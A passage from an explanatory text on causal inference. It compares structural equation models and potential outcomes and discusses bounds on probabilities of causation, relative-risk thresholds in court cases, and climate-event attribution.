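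## Are structural models and potential outcomes the same theory?

Researchers who emulate a trial often use potential outcomes to define the effect they want to estimate, then use a causal graph to decide what to adjust for. This is safe only if the two frameworks agree. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a list of open problems in causal inference, describes structural equations and potential outcomes as formally equivalent "under some common assumptions". Pearl makes the stronger claim that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". Some researchers deny this, and the two camps still argue about what can count as a cause.

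### From equations to potential outcomes and back

To get potential outcomes from a structural model, we define Y(x) as the value Y takes after do(X = x), with the unit's background variables left as they are. In the lawn model the units are days, and the weather and the timer settle everything about a day:

| Kind of day | Probability | Wet if we make it rain, Y(1) | Wet if we prevent rain, Y(0) |
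|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain only | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |

The mean of Y(1) is 1 and the mean of Y(0) is 0.4, so the average effect is 0.6, as before.

We can also go the other way. Patient 1 in the drug example would be ill for 10 days without the drug and 8 days with it. We make the pair (10, 8) that patient's background variable and write:

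days ill ← the first number of the pair if untreated, the second if treated

This equation is only a lookup table for the two potential outcomes. It doesn't describe how the drug works, so a structural model doesn't have to describe a mechanism.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* recommends working with such lists directly. A list makes explicit how a unit's outcomes under different treatments are related, which an equation can obscure, as in the sandy hollows example.

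### One assumption in two languages

For the kidney stones, we assumed that treatment was ignorable given stone size. To translate this, we write three equations, where a, b and c are background variables:

- stone size ← a
- treatment ← f(stone size, b)
- success ← g(stone size, treatment, c)

A patient's outcome under surgery is then g(stone size, surgery, c). Among patients with stones of the same size, this outcome varies only with c, and the treatment they actually get varies only with b. If b and c are independent, treatment is ignorable given stone size. In structural terms, ignorability therefore means that nothing left out of the model affects both the surgeon's choice and the result. A surgeon can dispute this, for example by pointing out that frailty belongs in both b and c.

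However, structural modellers often assume that all the background variables are mutually independent, which is a much stronger claim than ignorability. Wang, Richardson and Robins show how much stronger in *Causal Inference*. Suppose stones are large or small, and each treatment succeeds or fails. A full description of a patient gives her stone size, the treatment she would get with each size, and whether treatment would succeed for each of the four combinations of size and treatment. These are seven yes-or-no facts, so there are 2⁷ = 128 kinds of patient. Their proportions add up to 1, so 127 of them can vary freely.

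| What we assume | Numbers still free |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 |
| Given stone size, treatment is independent of Y(1), and also of Y(0) | 123 |
| Given stone size, treatment is independent of the pair Y(1) and Y(0) | 121 |
| All the background variables are independent | 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 |

The second row is enough for the adjustment formula. The last row adds further assumptions, for example that the treatment a patient would get if her stones were large is independent of how she would fare if they were small. No trial could test this, because no patient has both large stones and only small ones. Statisticians call these cross-world assumptions.

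The extra assumptions let us answer more questions. Suppose a lottery decides who gets a drug, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Of those who take it, 70% have low blood pressure afterwards, compared with 30% of the others. Among those who take it, 80% recover if their blood pressure is low and 50% if it isn't, so 71% of them recover. Without the drug, 40% recover.

We might ask how much of this 31-point benefit would remain if the drug left everyone's blood pressure as it would have been without it. We combine the recovery rates of the treated patients with the blood pressures of the untreated:

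0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

So 19 of the 31 points don't depend on lowering blood pressure. But the calculation assumes that a patient's blood pressure without the drug is independent of how she would do with the drug at any given blood pressure. Randomising the drug doesn't guarantee this, and we can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time. Anyone who accepts the 19 points relies on this assumption, whichever notation they use.

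### A graph for one world at a time

In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced a kind of graph that contains potential outcomes but makes no cross-world assumptions. They called it a single-world intervention graph. To draw one for the kidney stones, we start from the ordinary graph, in which stone size affects both treatment and success, and treatment affects success. We then split treatment into two nodes. T is the treatment the patient would get anyway, and it keeps the incoming arrow. The fixed value t is the treatment we impose, and it keeps the outgoing arrow. Success now responds to t, so we relabel it Y(t):

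T ← stone size → Y(t) ← t

The only path between T and Y(t) runs through stone size, and adjusting for stone size blocks it. The graph therefore implies ignorability given stone size.

Splitting the node also lets us ask how patients who had a puncture would have done with surgery. T records the puncture, while t is set to surgery. Pearl's do-notation can't express this question directly, because do(treatment = surgery) overwrites the treatment the patients actually had.

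The single-world graph shows one imposed treatment at a time, so Y(1) and Y(0) never appear together and the graph doesn't specify how they are related. Balke and Pearl's twin network shows two worlds together. The single-world graph can still reveal independences that are easy to miss. Pearl writes in his textbook that a certain causal graph doesn't imply a particular independence between an outcome and a treatment, but Wang, Richardson and Robins read that independence off the corresponding single-world graph.

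### Rules for counterfactuals

If potential outcomes come from structural equations, they have to obey certain rules. Galles and Pearl named three of them in the 1990s:

- **Effectiveness:** a variable that we set to a value has that value. If we prevent rain, it doesn't rain.
- **Composition:** forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. If the sprinkler would stay off when we prevent rain, then preventing rain and also holding the sprinkler off leaves the ground just as dry.
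- **Reversibility:** if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y without any intervention. If each of two friends would go to a party if the other went, both go.

Reversibility looks wrong, since the two friends might both stay at home even though each would go if the other did. Lewis's theory allows this, because the closest world in which one of them goes can be a world in which both do. Structural models exclude it if we require the equations to have exactly one solution after every intervention. Equations that make each friend go exactly when the other does have two solutions, both going and neither going, so they fail this requirement.

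The difference arises only when variables affect each other in a loop. Galles and Pearl's *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) showed that without loops, the rules of effectiveness and composition are enough, and both already hold in Lewis's theory. Their proof assumed that we already know the causal order of the variables. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) removed that assumption and gave complete sets of rules for models without loops, models with loops but unique solutions, and models with any number of solutions. A set of rules is complete if we can derive from it every statement that holds in all models of that kind.

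The definition of potential outcomes doesn't require them to obey these rules, since we can write any numbers we like in a table. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, worked out which tables a structural model can reproduce. Assuming effectiveness, it can reproduce a table if and only if we can fill in outcomes for every intervention missing from the table without violating composition or reversibility.

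No structural model can reproduce a table of potential outcomes in which a patient took aspirin and recovered, but the patient's entry for "recovers if given aspirin" is "no". Such a table violates consistency, which is composition with no other intervention. But if the patient took a strong tablet and the entry describes a weak one, as could happen with Imbens and Rubin's mixed supply of aspirin, giving the two strengths separate treatment values removes the contradiction.

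Ibeling and Icard proved that every table of potential outcomes is a coarser description of some table that a structural model can reproduce. The finer variables are guaranteed to exist mathematically, but they may not correspond to anything real, such as the strength of a tablet.

They also found that work on potential outcomes had been relying on composition without stating it. The draft lottery estimate assumed that there were no defiers and that eligibility affected earnings only through service. In general, those two assumptions aren't enough. Ibeling and Icard constructed populations that satisfy both, in which the formula gives 0.5 but the true effect on compliers can be as high as 0.75. The estimate also requires that forcing a man to serve has the same effect as both forcing him to serve and making him eligible, which follows from the other assumptions only if we accept composition.

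### Do the two theories mean the same thing?

The psychologist Keith Markus thinks that Pearl's theory can be rewritten in Rubin's notation, but that this doesn't show that Rubin's own theory has the same content (*Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, 2021). We could also write Pearl's theory in Lewis's notation if we redefined "closest world" as "the model after an intervention", but Lewis meant something else by "closest world".

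The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied a year later. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl’s causal modelling frameworks*, answers three of Markus's arguments.

Markus first argues that a structural model with no double-headed arrow between treatment and success rules out a hidden cause of both, whereas the corresponding potential-outcome model can leave the question open. Weinberger answers that the structural modeller can add the arrow, but he concedes that the arrow can then mean either that there is a hidden cause or that there might be one, and the graph doesn't distinguish the two.

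Markus also points out that Pearl's counterfactuals are relative to a model. If the gardener's model has the wrong timer, it will give wrong answers about what would have happened on Tuesday, whereas Rubin's Y(0) simply refers to Tuesday's outcome without rain. Weinberger replies that a correct model of Tuesday exists and gives the right answer. The gardener can write Y(0) without assuming anything about the timer, but would have to assume something about it to fill in the value of Y(0) on a rainy day.

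The third argument concerns variables that must be equal. Suppose we record rainfall in both millimetres and inches. Structural equations let us change one and leave the other alone, which is impossible. Weinberger answers that if two variables represent the same quantity, we lose nothing by keeping only one.

Weinberger argues that we should ask whether each framework has some model for every situation the other can describe, not whether a particular pair of models match. That seems the right test for someone choosing which framework to learn, and Ibeling and Icard's theorem supports it. But Markus's warning matters to someone translating an argument, because a researcher who replaces "treatment is ignorable" with a standard structural model may go from 123 free numbers to 19 without noticing. Weinberger agrees that Pearl hasn't proved the two theories equivalent in Markus's stronger sense.

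### Is consistency a theorem?

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele treats consistency, the rule that links observed outcomes to potential ones, as an assumption that researchers must check in each study. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl argues that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals.

Weinberger discusses a job programme that helps volunteers, but people forced to take part might resent it and gain nothing. In VanderWeele's terms, consistency may then fail, as it may for mothers persuaded to breastfeed. Pearl would say that consistency holds and the model is wrong, because it implies that the programme helps people forced into it.

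Pearl and VanderWeele would both have to find out whether forced participants benefit, so they disagree mainly about where to record the problem. The choice still matters in practice, because someone running a trial with volunteers may have no opinion about forced participants, and Pearl's approach requires a model that covers them. VanderWeele's approach lets the researcher make a narrower claim, but the result is harder to apply elsewhere.

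### Can obesity be a cause?

Holland thought that something can be a cause only if we could at least imagine assigning it in an experiment. The slogan for this is "no causation without manipulation". He considered three explanations of why a student did well in an exam:

- Her teacher coached her. This can be a cause, because the teacher could have not coached her.
- She studied. Holland found this unclear, because making someone study isn't the same as her choosing to.
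- She is a woman. Holland thought this could only describe an association, because changing the attribute would make her a different unit.

Epidemiologists have a similar argument about obesity. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is ill-defined, because it depends on how people lose weight. Suppose 10% of a group of obese people would die within ten years. The figure might be 6% if they all lost 20 kilograms through exercise, 8% if they did so through diet and 12% if they did so by taking up smoking to suppress their appetite. Losing 20 kilograms would then have no single effect on their mortality.

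In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl replies that these figures mix the effect of weight with the side effects of exercise, diet and smoking. By do(obesity) he means a change that "Lady Nature" could make to body fat alone. If that would reduce deaths to 8%, then the side effects of exercise prevent a further 2 deaths per 100 people, and those of smoking cause 4. He compares this to tyre pressure. Nobody can change it without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, yet we still talk about its effect on how bumpy a ride is.

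The comparison works for tyres because we know that the ride depends on the pressure, regardless of how we produced it. Whether the body responds to fat in the same way is an empirical question. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal to test this by randomly assigning people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If health improves by similar amounts under each treatment, the weight loss itself is probably responsible. If it doesn't, Pearl's 8% may still be well defined, but we would need to model the side effects to estimate it, and no doctor could offer a patient the weight loss without them.

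Some epidemiologists think that restricting causes to interventions excludes too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that it would rule out high blood pressure and BRCA1 gene variants, which epidemiologists have long studied as causes of disease. VanderWeele and others answered that an intervention must be well defined but need not be humanly possible. In an *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) asked what makes an intervention well defined, which remains the difficult question.

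Whether race and sex can be causes seems to depend on the claim. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* accepts that they can be causes in a general sense, but urges care with claims such as that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean. It is hard to say what else about their lives we should imagine changing. A narrower question can be much clearer. A researcher can't assign a sex to job applicants, but can send employers applications that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. This tests the effect of the employer's belief about the applicant's sex, which may be enough for a discrimination case.

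This disagreement is substantive, but choosing a framework doesn't settle it. The notation allows a statistician to write Y(obese) and a structural modeller to refuse to write do(sex). Weinberger observes that people who use graphs get used to intervening on any variable they have drawn, while people who start from experiments tend to ask how they would carry out the intervention.

### Do economists need graphs?

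Pearl argues that graphs give researchers "conceptual clarity". In a 2020 review of both approaches, the economist Guido Imbens preferred potential outcomes for applied work because they offer "guidance to researchers and policy makers for practical implementation".

Economists might find graphs limiting for technical reasons. Price and the amount people buy affect each other, but the usual causal graphs don't allow loops. Structural equations do, so this is an objection to graphs, not to structural models in general. A graph also can't express the assumption that a treatment never makes anyone worse off. On the other hand, Wang, Richardson and Robins note that people who use potential outcomes sometimes assume ignorability without explaining why it should hold. Drawing a graph forces them to say which hidden causes they are ruling out.

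The economist James Heckman is dissatisfied with both frameworks. His discussion paper argues that economists who use either one uncritically lose much of what their own field's causal models offer, including ways to handle causes that operate simultaneously.

Wang, Richardson and Robins recommend defining the effect in potential outcomes, using a graph or structural equations to decide which assumptions are plausible, and then working out a formula. Angrist's draft study shows why a researcher might want both potential outcomes and a graph. A graph represents the assumption that eligibility affected earnings only through service by leaving out an arrow from eligibility to earnings, and a critic can challenge it by drawing another path, through staying at college. But arrows can't express the assumption that no man would have volunteered if ineligible but not served if eligible, because it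 concerns what each man would have done in both cases.

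## What can data show about a single case?

Even a perfect experiment can leave open what a treatment did to a particular person. Suppose a trial assigns a drug by lottery to so many patients that chance errors are negligible, and half the patients recover in each arm. Two very different populations would produce this result:

| What happens to the patient | First population | Second population |
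|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers in neither case | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |

In the first population the drug does nothing, and in the second it cures half the patients and harms the other half. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models like these and imagine a patient who took the drug and died. In the first model she would have died without it too, but in the second she would have survived. The trial results are the same in both models, and in their version so are the records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, so these data can't show whether the drug killed her.

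Mixtures of the two populations also fit the trial's results. The trial shows only that the drug cures exactly as many patients as it harms, and the share cured could be anything from none to half.

### How common is the problem?

The sandy hollows in the garden raised the same difficulty, and one might hope that such cases are rare. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, dashes that hope. It concerns the three levels of question (association, intervention and counterfactuals) and has two parts:

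- Whatever the true structural model is, some other model gives the same answers to every question about associations but a different answer to some question about interventions.
- For almost every true model, some other model gives the same answers to every question about interventions, and so matches every possible experiment, but gives a different answer to some counterfactual question.

"Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions still exist, just as a dart can land on a particular point although the chance of hitting that point is zero. One exception is a model in which Y copies X. An experiment then shows that Y is 1 whenever we set X to 1 and 0 whenever we set X to 0, so we know what Y would have been in every individual case had X been different.

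The proof of the second part relies on a small change that no experiment can detect. In the first population above, we could move 1% of the patients out of each of the top two rows and into each of the bottom two. Half the patients would still recover in each arm, but the drug would now cure some people and harm others. A similar change is possible in nearly any model where the treatment doesn't completely determine the outcome.

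The theorem shows that some counterfactual question stays open, not that all of them do, and it applies to someone who has data but no knowledge of the mechanism. "Almost every" refers to mathematical models, and the ones that interest us aren't drawn at random. People deliberately build things that come close to being exceptions, such as ordinary light switches. The theorem also doesn't specify how much remains open. An experiment can leave a wide range of possible answers or a narrow one.

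### Necessity and sufficiency

To work out the range, we need to define what we are looking for. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, study three quantities. X is 1 for people exposed to the supposed cause, and Y is 1 for people who have the outcome:

- **Probability of necessity:** P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among exposed people who had the outcome, this is the share who would not have had it without the exposure. It is the but-for test expressed as a probability.
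- **Probability of sufficiency:** P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among unexposed people who did not have the outcome, this is the share who would have had it if exposed.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). This is the share of the whole population who would have the outcome if exposed and not otherwise.

If the gardener's timer ignores the weather, the probability that rain was necessary for wet ground is 0.6, as we found earlier. The probability of sufficiency is 1, because rain would have wetted the ground on every dry day. The third quantity combines the other two:

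0.30 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.60

Here 0.30 is the share of days with rain and wet ground, and 0.42 is the share with neither.

A cause can have a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. Tian and Pearl describe someone who shoots at a person from 1,000 metres away and kills them. The victim would have lived without the shot, but the probability of sufficiency is very low because such shots hardly ever hit. They also consider a fire that needed both a struck match and oxygen. Striking a match in an ordinary room is very likely to start a fire, because oxygen is nearly always there. Adding oxygen to a room is unlikely to start one, because people seldom strike matches. This difference may be part of why we blame the match. The explanation resembles Halpern's appeal to what is normal, but uses frequencies instead of a ranking.

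### What a trial tells us

Suppose a trial finds that 3% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, against 1% of unexposed people. (No ethics committee would allow this trial, but it keeps confounding out of the way.) In a population of 1,000, 30 people would fall ill if everyone were exposed, and 10 would if nobody were. The trial doesn't tell us how many people are in both groups. The two extremes are:

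| | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ill whether or not exposed | 10 | 0 |
| Ill only if exposed | 20 | 30 |
| Ill only if not exposed | 0 | 10 |
| Ill in neither case | 970 | 960 |
| Probability of necessity | 20/30 = 2/3 | 30/30 = 1 |

At most 10 of the 30 people who fall ill when exposed would have fallen ill without exposure, so the exposure was necessary for the illness of at least 20. It might have been necessary for all 30, if the chemical protects all 10 people who would fall ill without it. The lottery makes the exposed group typical of the population, so the same proportions apply to the people who were actually exposed.

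If r₁ is the risk with exposure and r₀ the risk without it, the general result is:

1 − r₀/r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − r₀)/r₁

We replace the left side with 0 if it is negative and the right side with 1 if it is greater than 1. For any rare outcome, the upper limit is 1. In the trial where half the patients recovered in each arm, the limits are 0 and 1, so we learn nothing from the trial about whether a particular recovery was due to the drug.

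The same reasoning gives limits for the other two quantities. Between 20 and 30 of the 1,000 people would be ill only if exposed, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency is 2% to 3%. The probability of sufficiency is 20/990 to 30/990, which is also about 2% to 3%. So if an exposed person falls ill, the chemical probably caused the illness, but exposure would make very few healthy unexposed people ill.

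If we assume that exposure never prevents the illness, the left column of the table applies and the probability of necessity is exactly 2/3. This assumption resembles the one about defiers in the draft lottery. It is safe for rain and wet ground, and may be reasonable for a poison, but it fails for the many drugs that help some patients and harm others.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider the case where illness is partly a matter of pure chance, so that even a complete description of a person wouldn't settle whether they fall ill. They prove that the limits stay the same, but the exact figure of 2/3 becomes hard to justify because it relies on the assumption that exposure never prevents the illness. In their models, this assumption means that anyone with even the slightest risk without the chemical would be certain to fall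 ill with it.

At the other extreme, suppose there are no hidden differences between people, and everyone has a 3% risk with the chemical and a 1% risk without it. On Watson and Beckers's account, an exposed person who fell ill would have had a 99% chance of staying well without the exposure, because their outcome would in effect be a new draw with a 1% risk. So the same trial is compatible with a 67% chance and a 99% chance, depending on whether we think it was already determined who would fall ill.

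### Adding records of what people chose

Records without random assignment are a poor guide to average effects, but combined with an experiment they can narrow the answer about single cases. Suppose the gardener's awning keeps the rain off on randomly chosen days, and the ground stays dry on 60% of them. Without rain, the ground would be wet on about 40 days in 100. In the notes, 28 of these are rainless days when the sprinkler ran. The other 12 must be rainy days on which the sprinkler would have wet the ground anyway. So the rain was necessary for the ground to be wet on 18 of the 30 rainy days.

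If someone unplugs the timer when the forecast predicts rain, the ground under the awning is dry on 72 days in 100 and wet on the other 28. The notes already account for all 28 with days when it didn't rain, so there was no rainy day on which the ground would have been wet without the rain. The rain was therefore necessary on all 30 rainy days. From the awning experiment alone, we would have estimated a 72% chance that the ground would be dry without rain, which is right for a day picked at random but wrong for the days on which it rained.

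In general, if exposure never prevents the outcome, then:

probability of necessity = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

The first term comes from the records and the second from the experiment. If exposure might sometimes prevent the outcome, the formula gives a lower limit.

Tian and Pearl apply this to an imaginary lawsuit. Mr A took a drug and died, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the trial alone shows only that the probability of necessity is at least 1/8. The family produces records in which half of the patients chose the drug, and 0.2% of them died, compared with 2.8% of those who didn't take it. The non-users who died make up 1.4% of all patients, which is exactly the share who would die if nobody took the drug, according to the trial. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and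 the drug killed Mr A, even though the records seem to help the manufacturer.

This is because terminally ill patients in this example avoid the drug. Everyone who takes it would survive without it, so the drug caused any death among them.

The reasoning is correct, but the result is very sensitive to the trial's death rate without the drug. If that rate had been 1.5% instead of 1.4%, the lower limit would fall from 1 to 0. Tian and Pearl's figure of 1.4% is the lowest rate consistent with the records. A trial with 1,000 patients in each arm could easily miss the true rate by a few tenths of a percentage point. The method also assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that the drug has the same effect whether people choose it or are assigned to it.

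Records help in this way only when there is confounding. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) explains that if people's choices are unrelated to how they would respond, the records only repeat the experiment's results.

### Adding facts about the person

Facts about people before the exposure can also narrow the range. Suppose half the patients in the trial with 50% recovery in each arm carry a certain gene. Of the carriers, 90% recover with the drug and 10% without it, and for the other patients the figures are reversed. Then at least 80% of carriers, and so at least 40% of all patients, would recover with the drug but not without it. The gene data narrow the possible range for this share of all patients from 0–50% to 40–50%, which rules out the population in which the drug does nothing.

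The gain is often smaller. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calculated limits within groups of similar people and averaged them. According to Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, this method narrowed the range for the probability of necessity and sufficiency from 0–24% to 0–17% in a breast cancer study of 192 patients.

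Dividing a population into groups raises the average lower limit on the probability of necessity only if the exposure raises the risk in some groups and lowers it in others. But the limit for a particular person can change a lot even when the average stays the same. Suppose 5% of men and 1% of women exposed to the chemical get the illness, and 1% of each sex get it without exposure. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall risks are still 3% and 1%, and the lower limit is still 2/3. But the limit is 4/5 for exposed men who fell ill and 0 for exposed women who did.

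Deja also retells an example in which a health authority has too little vaccine and wants to find the people who would survive if vaccinated and die if not. The trial alone puts their share at 20–57% of older patients and 10–55% of younger ones. With records of who chose to be vaccinated, the ranges become 20–40% and 40–55%, which puts the younger patients first. (Researchers disagree about whether anyone should allocate treatment on this basis.)

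If researchers keep dividing people into finer groups, they end up with too few people in each group. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics and ten million people, half in an experiment and half in observational data. Of the 32,768 possible combinations of characteristics, only 529 appeared more than 1,300 times in each half. Deja's own method merges people into a few groups while keeping most of the relevant information. In simulations with 1,500 people, it achieved 80–85% of the narrowing that the full set of characteristics would allow.

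A limit is sharp if some model that fits all the data reaches it, so only new data or new assumptions could improve it. Tian and Pearl's limits are sharp, but they cover only exposures and outcomes with two values. Researchers had proposed formulas for more values and checked by computer that they were sharp for three or four. The direct calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of values grows, since ten treatments and ten outcomes would need 100 billion variables. Shu and Li proved in October 2026 that the formulas are sharp for any number of values.

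Their result applies when we have an experiment and records but know nothing else about the causal structure. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, show how to tighten the limits with partial knowledge, such as knowing a variable through which the treatment works, or having separate studies of several characteristics that nobody has measured together.

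### Relative risk in court

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's action more probably than not caused the injury, which generally means that the injury would not have happened without it. Evidence about a chemical or drug is often a relative risk, the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. The lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/(relative risk), so a relative risk above 2 makes the probability greater than a half.

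US courts adopted this rule in cases about the swine flu vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), which held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, the vaccine was more than 50% likely to have caused any given case among the vaccinated. In 1994, a reference manual for federal judges gave the threshold as a relative risk greater than 2.0. According to Schachtman Law, defence lawyers quickly treated this as a requirement for plaintiffs.

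The formula supports the rule in one direction only. These are the limits for several relative risks, if there is no confounding and the disease is rare:

| Relative risk | Example | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | Hormones and heart disease in the Women's Health Initiative trial | 22% to 100% |
| 1.5 | | 33% to 100% |
| 2 | The courts' threshold | 50% to 100% |
| 3 | The chemical above | 67% to 100% |
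| 9 | Smoking and lung cancer | 89% to 100% |

With a relative risk of 1.5, the probability that the exposure was the cause can be anywhere between 1/3 and 1, so the data don't show that it is below a half. The plaintiff may still lose, because the burden of proof is on the plaintiff, but the court would then be finding that the probability is unknown, not that it is below a half.

The range is this wide because the exposure might protect some people. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) showed that the rule still fails if we assume the exposure protects nobody, as we might for radiation or asbestos and cancer, and take the lower figure. It fails because an exposure can also make an illness come sooner.

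They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Six of the cases occur in the last five years, and none in the first five. Without the radiation, there would have been 18 cases in the 20 years. There are at least two ways this could have come about:

- The radiation caused leukaemia in six soldiers and did nothing to the other 18.
- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. The six most recent cases would have occurred after the 20 years were up, and the other 18 would have occurred within them, but later than they did.

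The relative risk is 24/18, or about 1.3, in both stories. Greenland and Robins call the share of cases that would not have occurred within the period the excess fraction, which is 25% here. They call the share of cases in which exposure played a part the etiologic fraction, which is 25% in the first story and 100% in the second. A count of cases after 20 years measures only the excess fraction. To learn the etiologic fraction, we need to know how the radiation causes the disease.

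The length of the study can therefore decide a lawsuit. In the earlier example of 1,000 women who start taking hormones, 56 have heart attacks within five years, compared with 50 among similar women who don't. The relative risk is only 1.12. But in the first year the figures are 24 and 10, a relative risk of 2.4. If a woman taking hormones had an attack in that year, there is at least a 58% chance that she wouldn't have had one that year without them. A court that looked only at the five-year figure would dismiss her claim.

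The etiologic fraction has its own drawback because it ignores how much earlier the exposure made the outcome happen. In another of Greenland and Robins's examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether he would otherwise have lived ten more seconds or 70 more years, but someone setting compensation would want to know which.

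Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that equating the two fractions is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and that the error has entered precedents and legislation. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* likewise concludes that proof requires a relative risk above 2 only under restrictive biological assumptions.

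A relative risk above 2 isn't always enough either. The study may be confounded, or the plaintiff may differ from the people in it, like the exposed women in the example where the chemical harms only men. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark, who studied the swine flu cases, thought that courts should consider people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that if we included every detail, the probability would always be 0 or 1, and nobody could calculate it. They think the law requires using the most specific characteristics for which there are reliable data. That seems a sensible reading of "more probable than not", but it means that the probability depends on the available evidence as well as on the plaintiff, so a new study could change it even if nothing about the plaintiff had changed.

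### Did climate change cause the flood?

Climate scientists face the same question after a flood or a heatwave. They estimate p₁, the chance of such an event in today's climate, and p₀, the chance in a climate without human influence. Nobody can observe the second climate, so they rely on models, in which they can remove the greenhouse gases that people have added. The fraction of attributable risk is:

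1 − p₀/p₁

The fraction of attributable risk is the same as the lower limit on the probability of necessity. In 2016, Hannart and colleagues proposed interpreting it as a probability of necessity.

Suppose a town floods after a downpour, and scientists estimate that the yearly chance of a downpour at least that heavy is 1.4% today and would be 1% without climate change. The attributable fraction is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. Extreme rain is rare and hard to simulate, so the estimate may be very uncertain. If the ratio of the two chances could plausibly be between 0.8 and 3, the fraction could be between 0 and 2/3. Longer records and better models would narrow that range.

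Better models wouldn't remove the other uncertainty, because 29% is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity unless warming never prevents a downpour. That assumption is plausible for some heatwaves, where warming mostly adds a little to each day's temperature. It is much less plausible for rain in one town, because in a cooler world that year's storms would have taken different paths, with some missing the town and others hitting it.

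If the atmosphere is sensitive enough, the year's weather in the cooler world might have been unrelated to the weather we had. The chance of a comparable downpour that year would then have been 1%, and the probability of necessity would be 99%. But this figure has little to do with greenhouse gases. A single aeroplane flight some months earlier might also have rearranged the weather, without making floods more likely in general, and its probability of necessity would be nearly 99% too. Almost anything passes the but-for test in a chaotic system. The fraction of attributable risk is more informative because it is zero for the aeroplane, but it is better described as a change in risk than as the probability that this flood would not have happened.

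The probability of sufficiency in the same example is (1.4% − 1%)/99%, or about 0.4%, so climate change was very far from guaranteeing a flood in any particular year. Someone planning flood defences would care more about the rise from 1% to 1.4% a year, because the added risk accumulates over the life of a building.

We can also ask how much warming added to the storm that occurred. Suppose the storm dropped 100 millimetres of rain but would have dropped 91 in a cooler climate. If the river overflows at 95 millimetres, warming passes the but-for test as a cause of the flood. If it overflows at 80, warming fails the test but still made the water deeper, much as radiation may bring forward a cancer that would have come anyway.

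*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the probability of necessity to outcomes measured on a scale. This lets us ask how likely it is that a downpour of at least 100 millimetres would have stayed below 90 without warming. Even if we assume that warming never reduces rainfall, the chances of each rainfall total with and without warming give only a range for the answer, because they don't show how much warming added to each storm.

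## Can causal inference do without counterfactuals?

Trials and records often leave a wide range of possible answers about a single case, because nobody sees the same person both with and without a treatment. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that most researchers don't need those answers. His paper *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) argued that counterfactuals are "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out what an action is likely to do. This claim covers whether aspirin would help someone's headache, but not whether aspirin cured a headache that has already gone.

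No data show both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient, so the relationship between them can't be observed. Dawid holds that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. In the trial where half the patients recover in each arm, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Either way, a doctor choosing between the drug and nothing can expect half the patients to recover. Any conclusion that depends on which of these is true relies on an assumption the trial can't check.

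Dawid also objects that potential outcomes are fatalistic. If we write down a pair of outcomes for a patient before treatment, we assume that her response to the drug is already settled but unknown. But her recovery might depend on an infection she catches next week, or on pure chance.

Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, compares using potential outcomes to an odd way of doing ordinary statistics. A statistician who doesn't know whether a coin is fair or bent considers how often it would land heads in each case. Statisticians don't write down the result that one particular toss would give in each case and ask how the two results are correlated. Dawid calls the corresponding correlation between potential outcomes "both unknowable and (fortunately!) irrelevant".

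### Observed and imposed treatments

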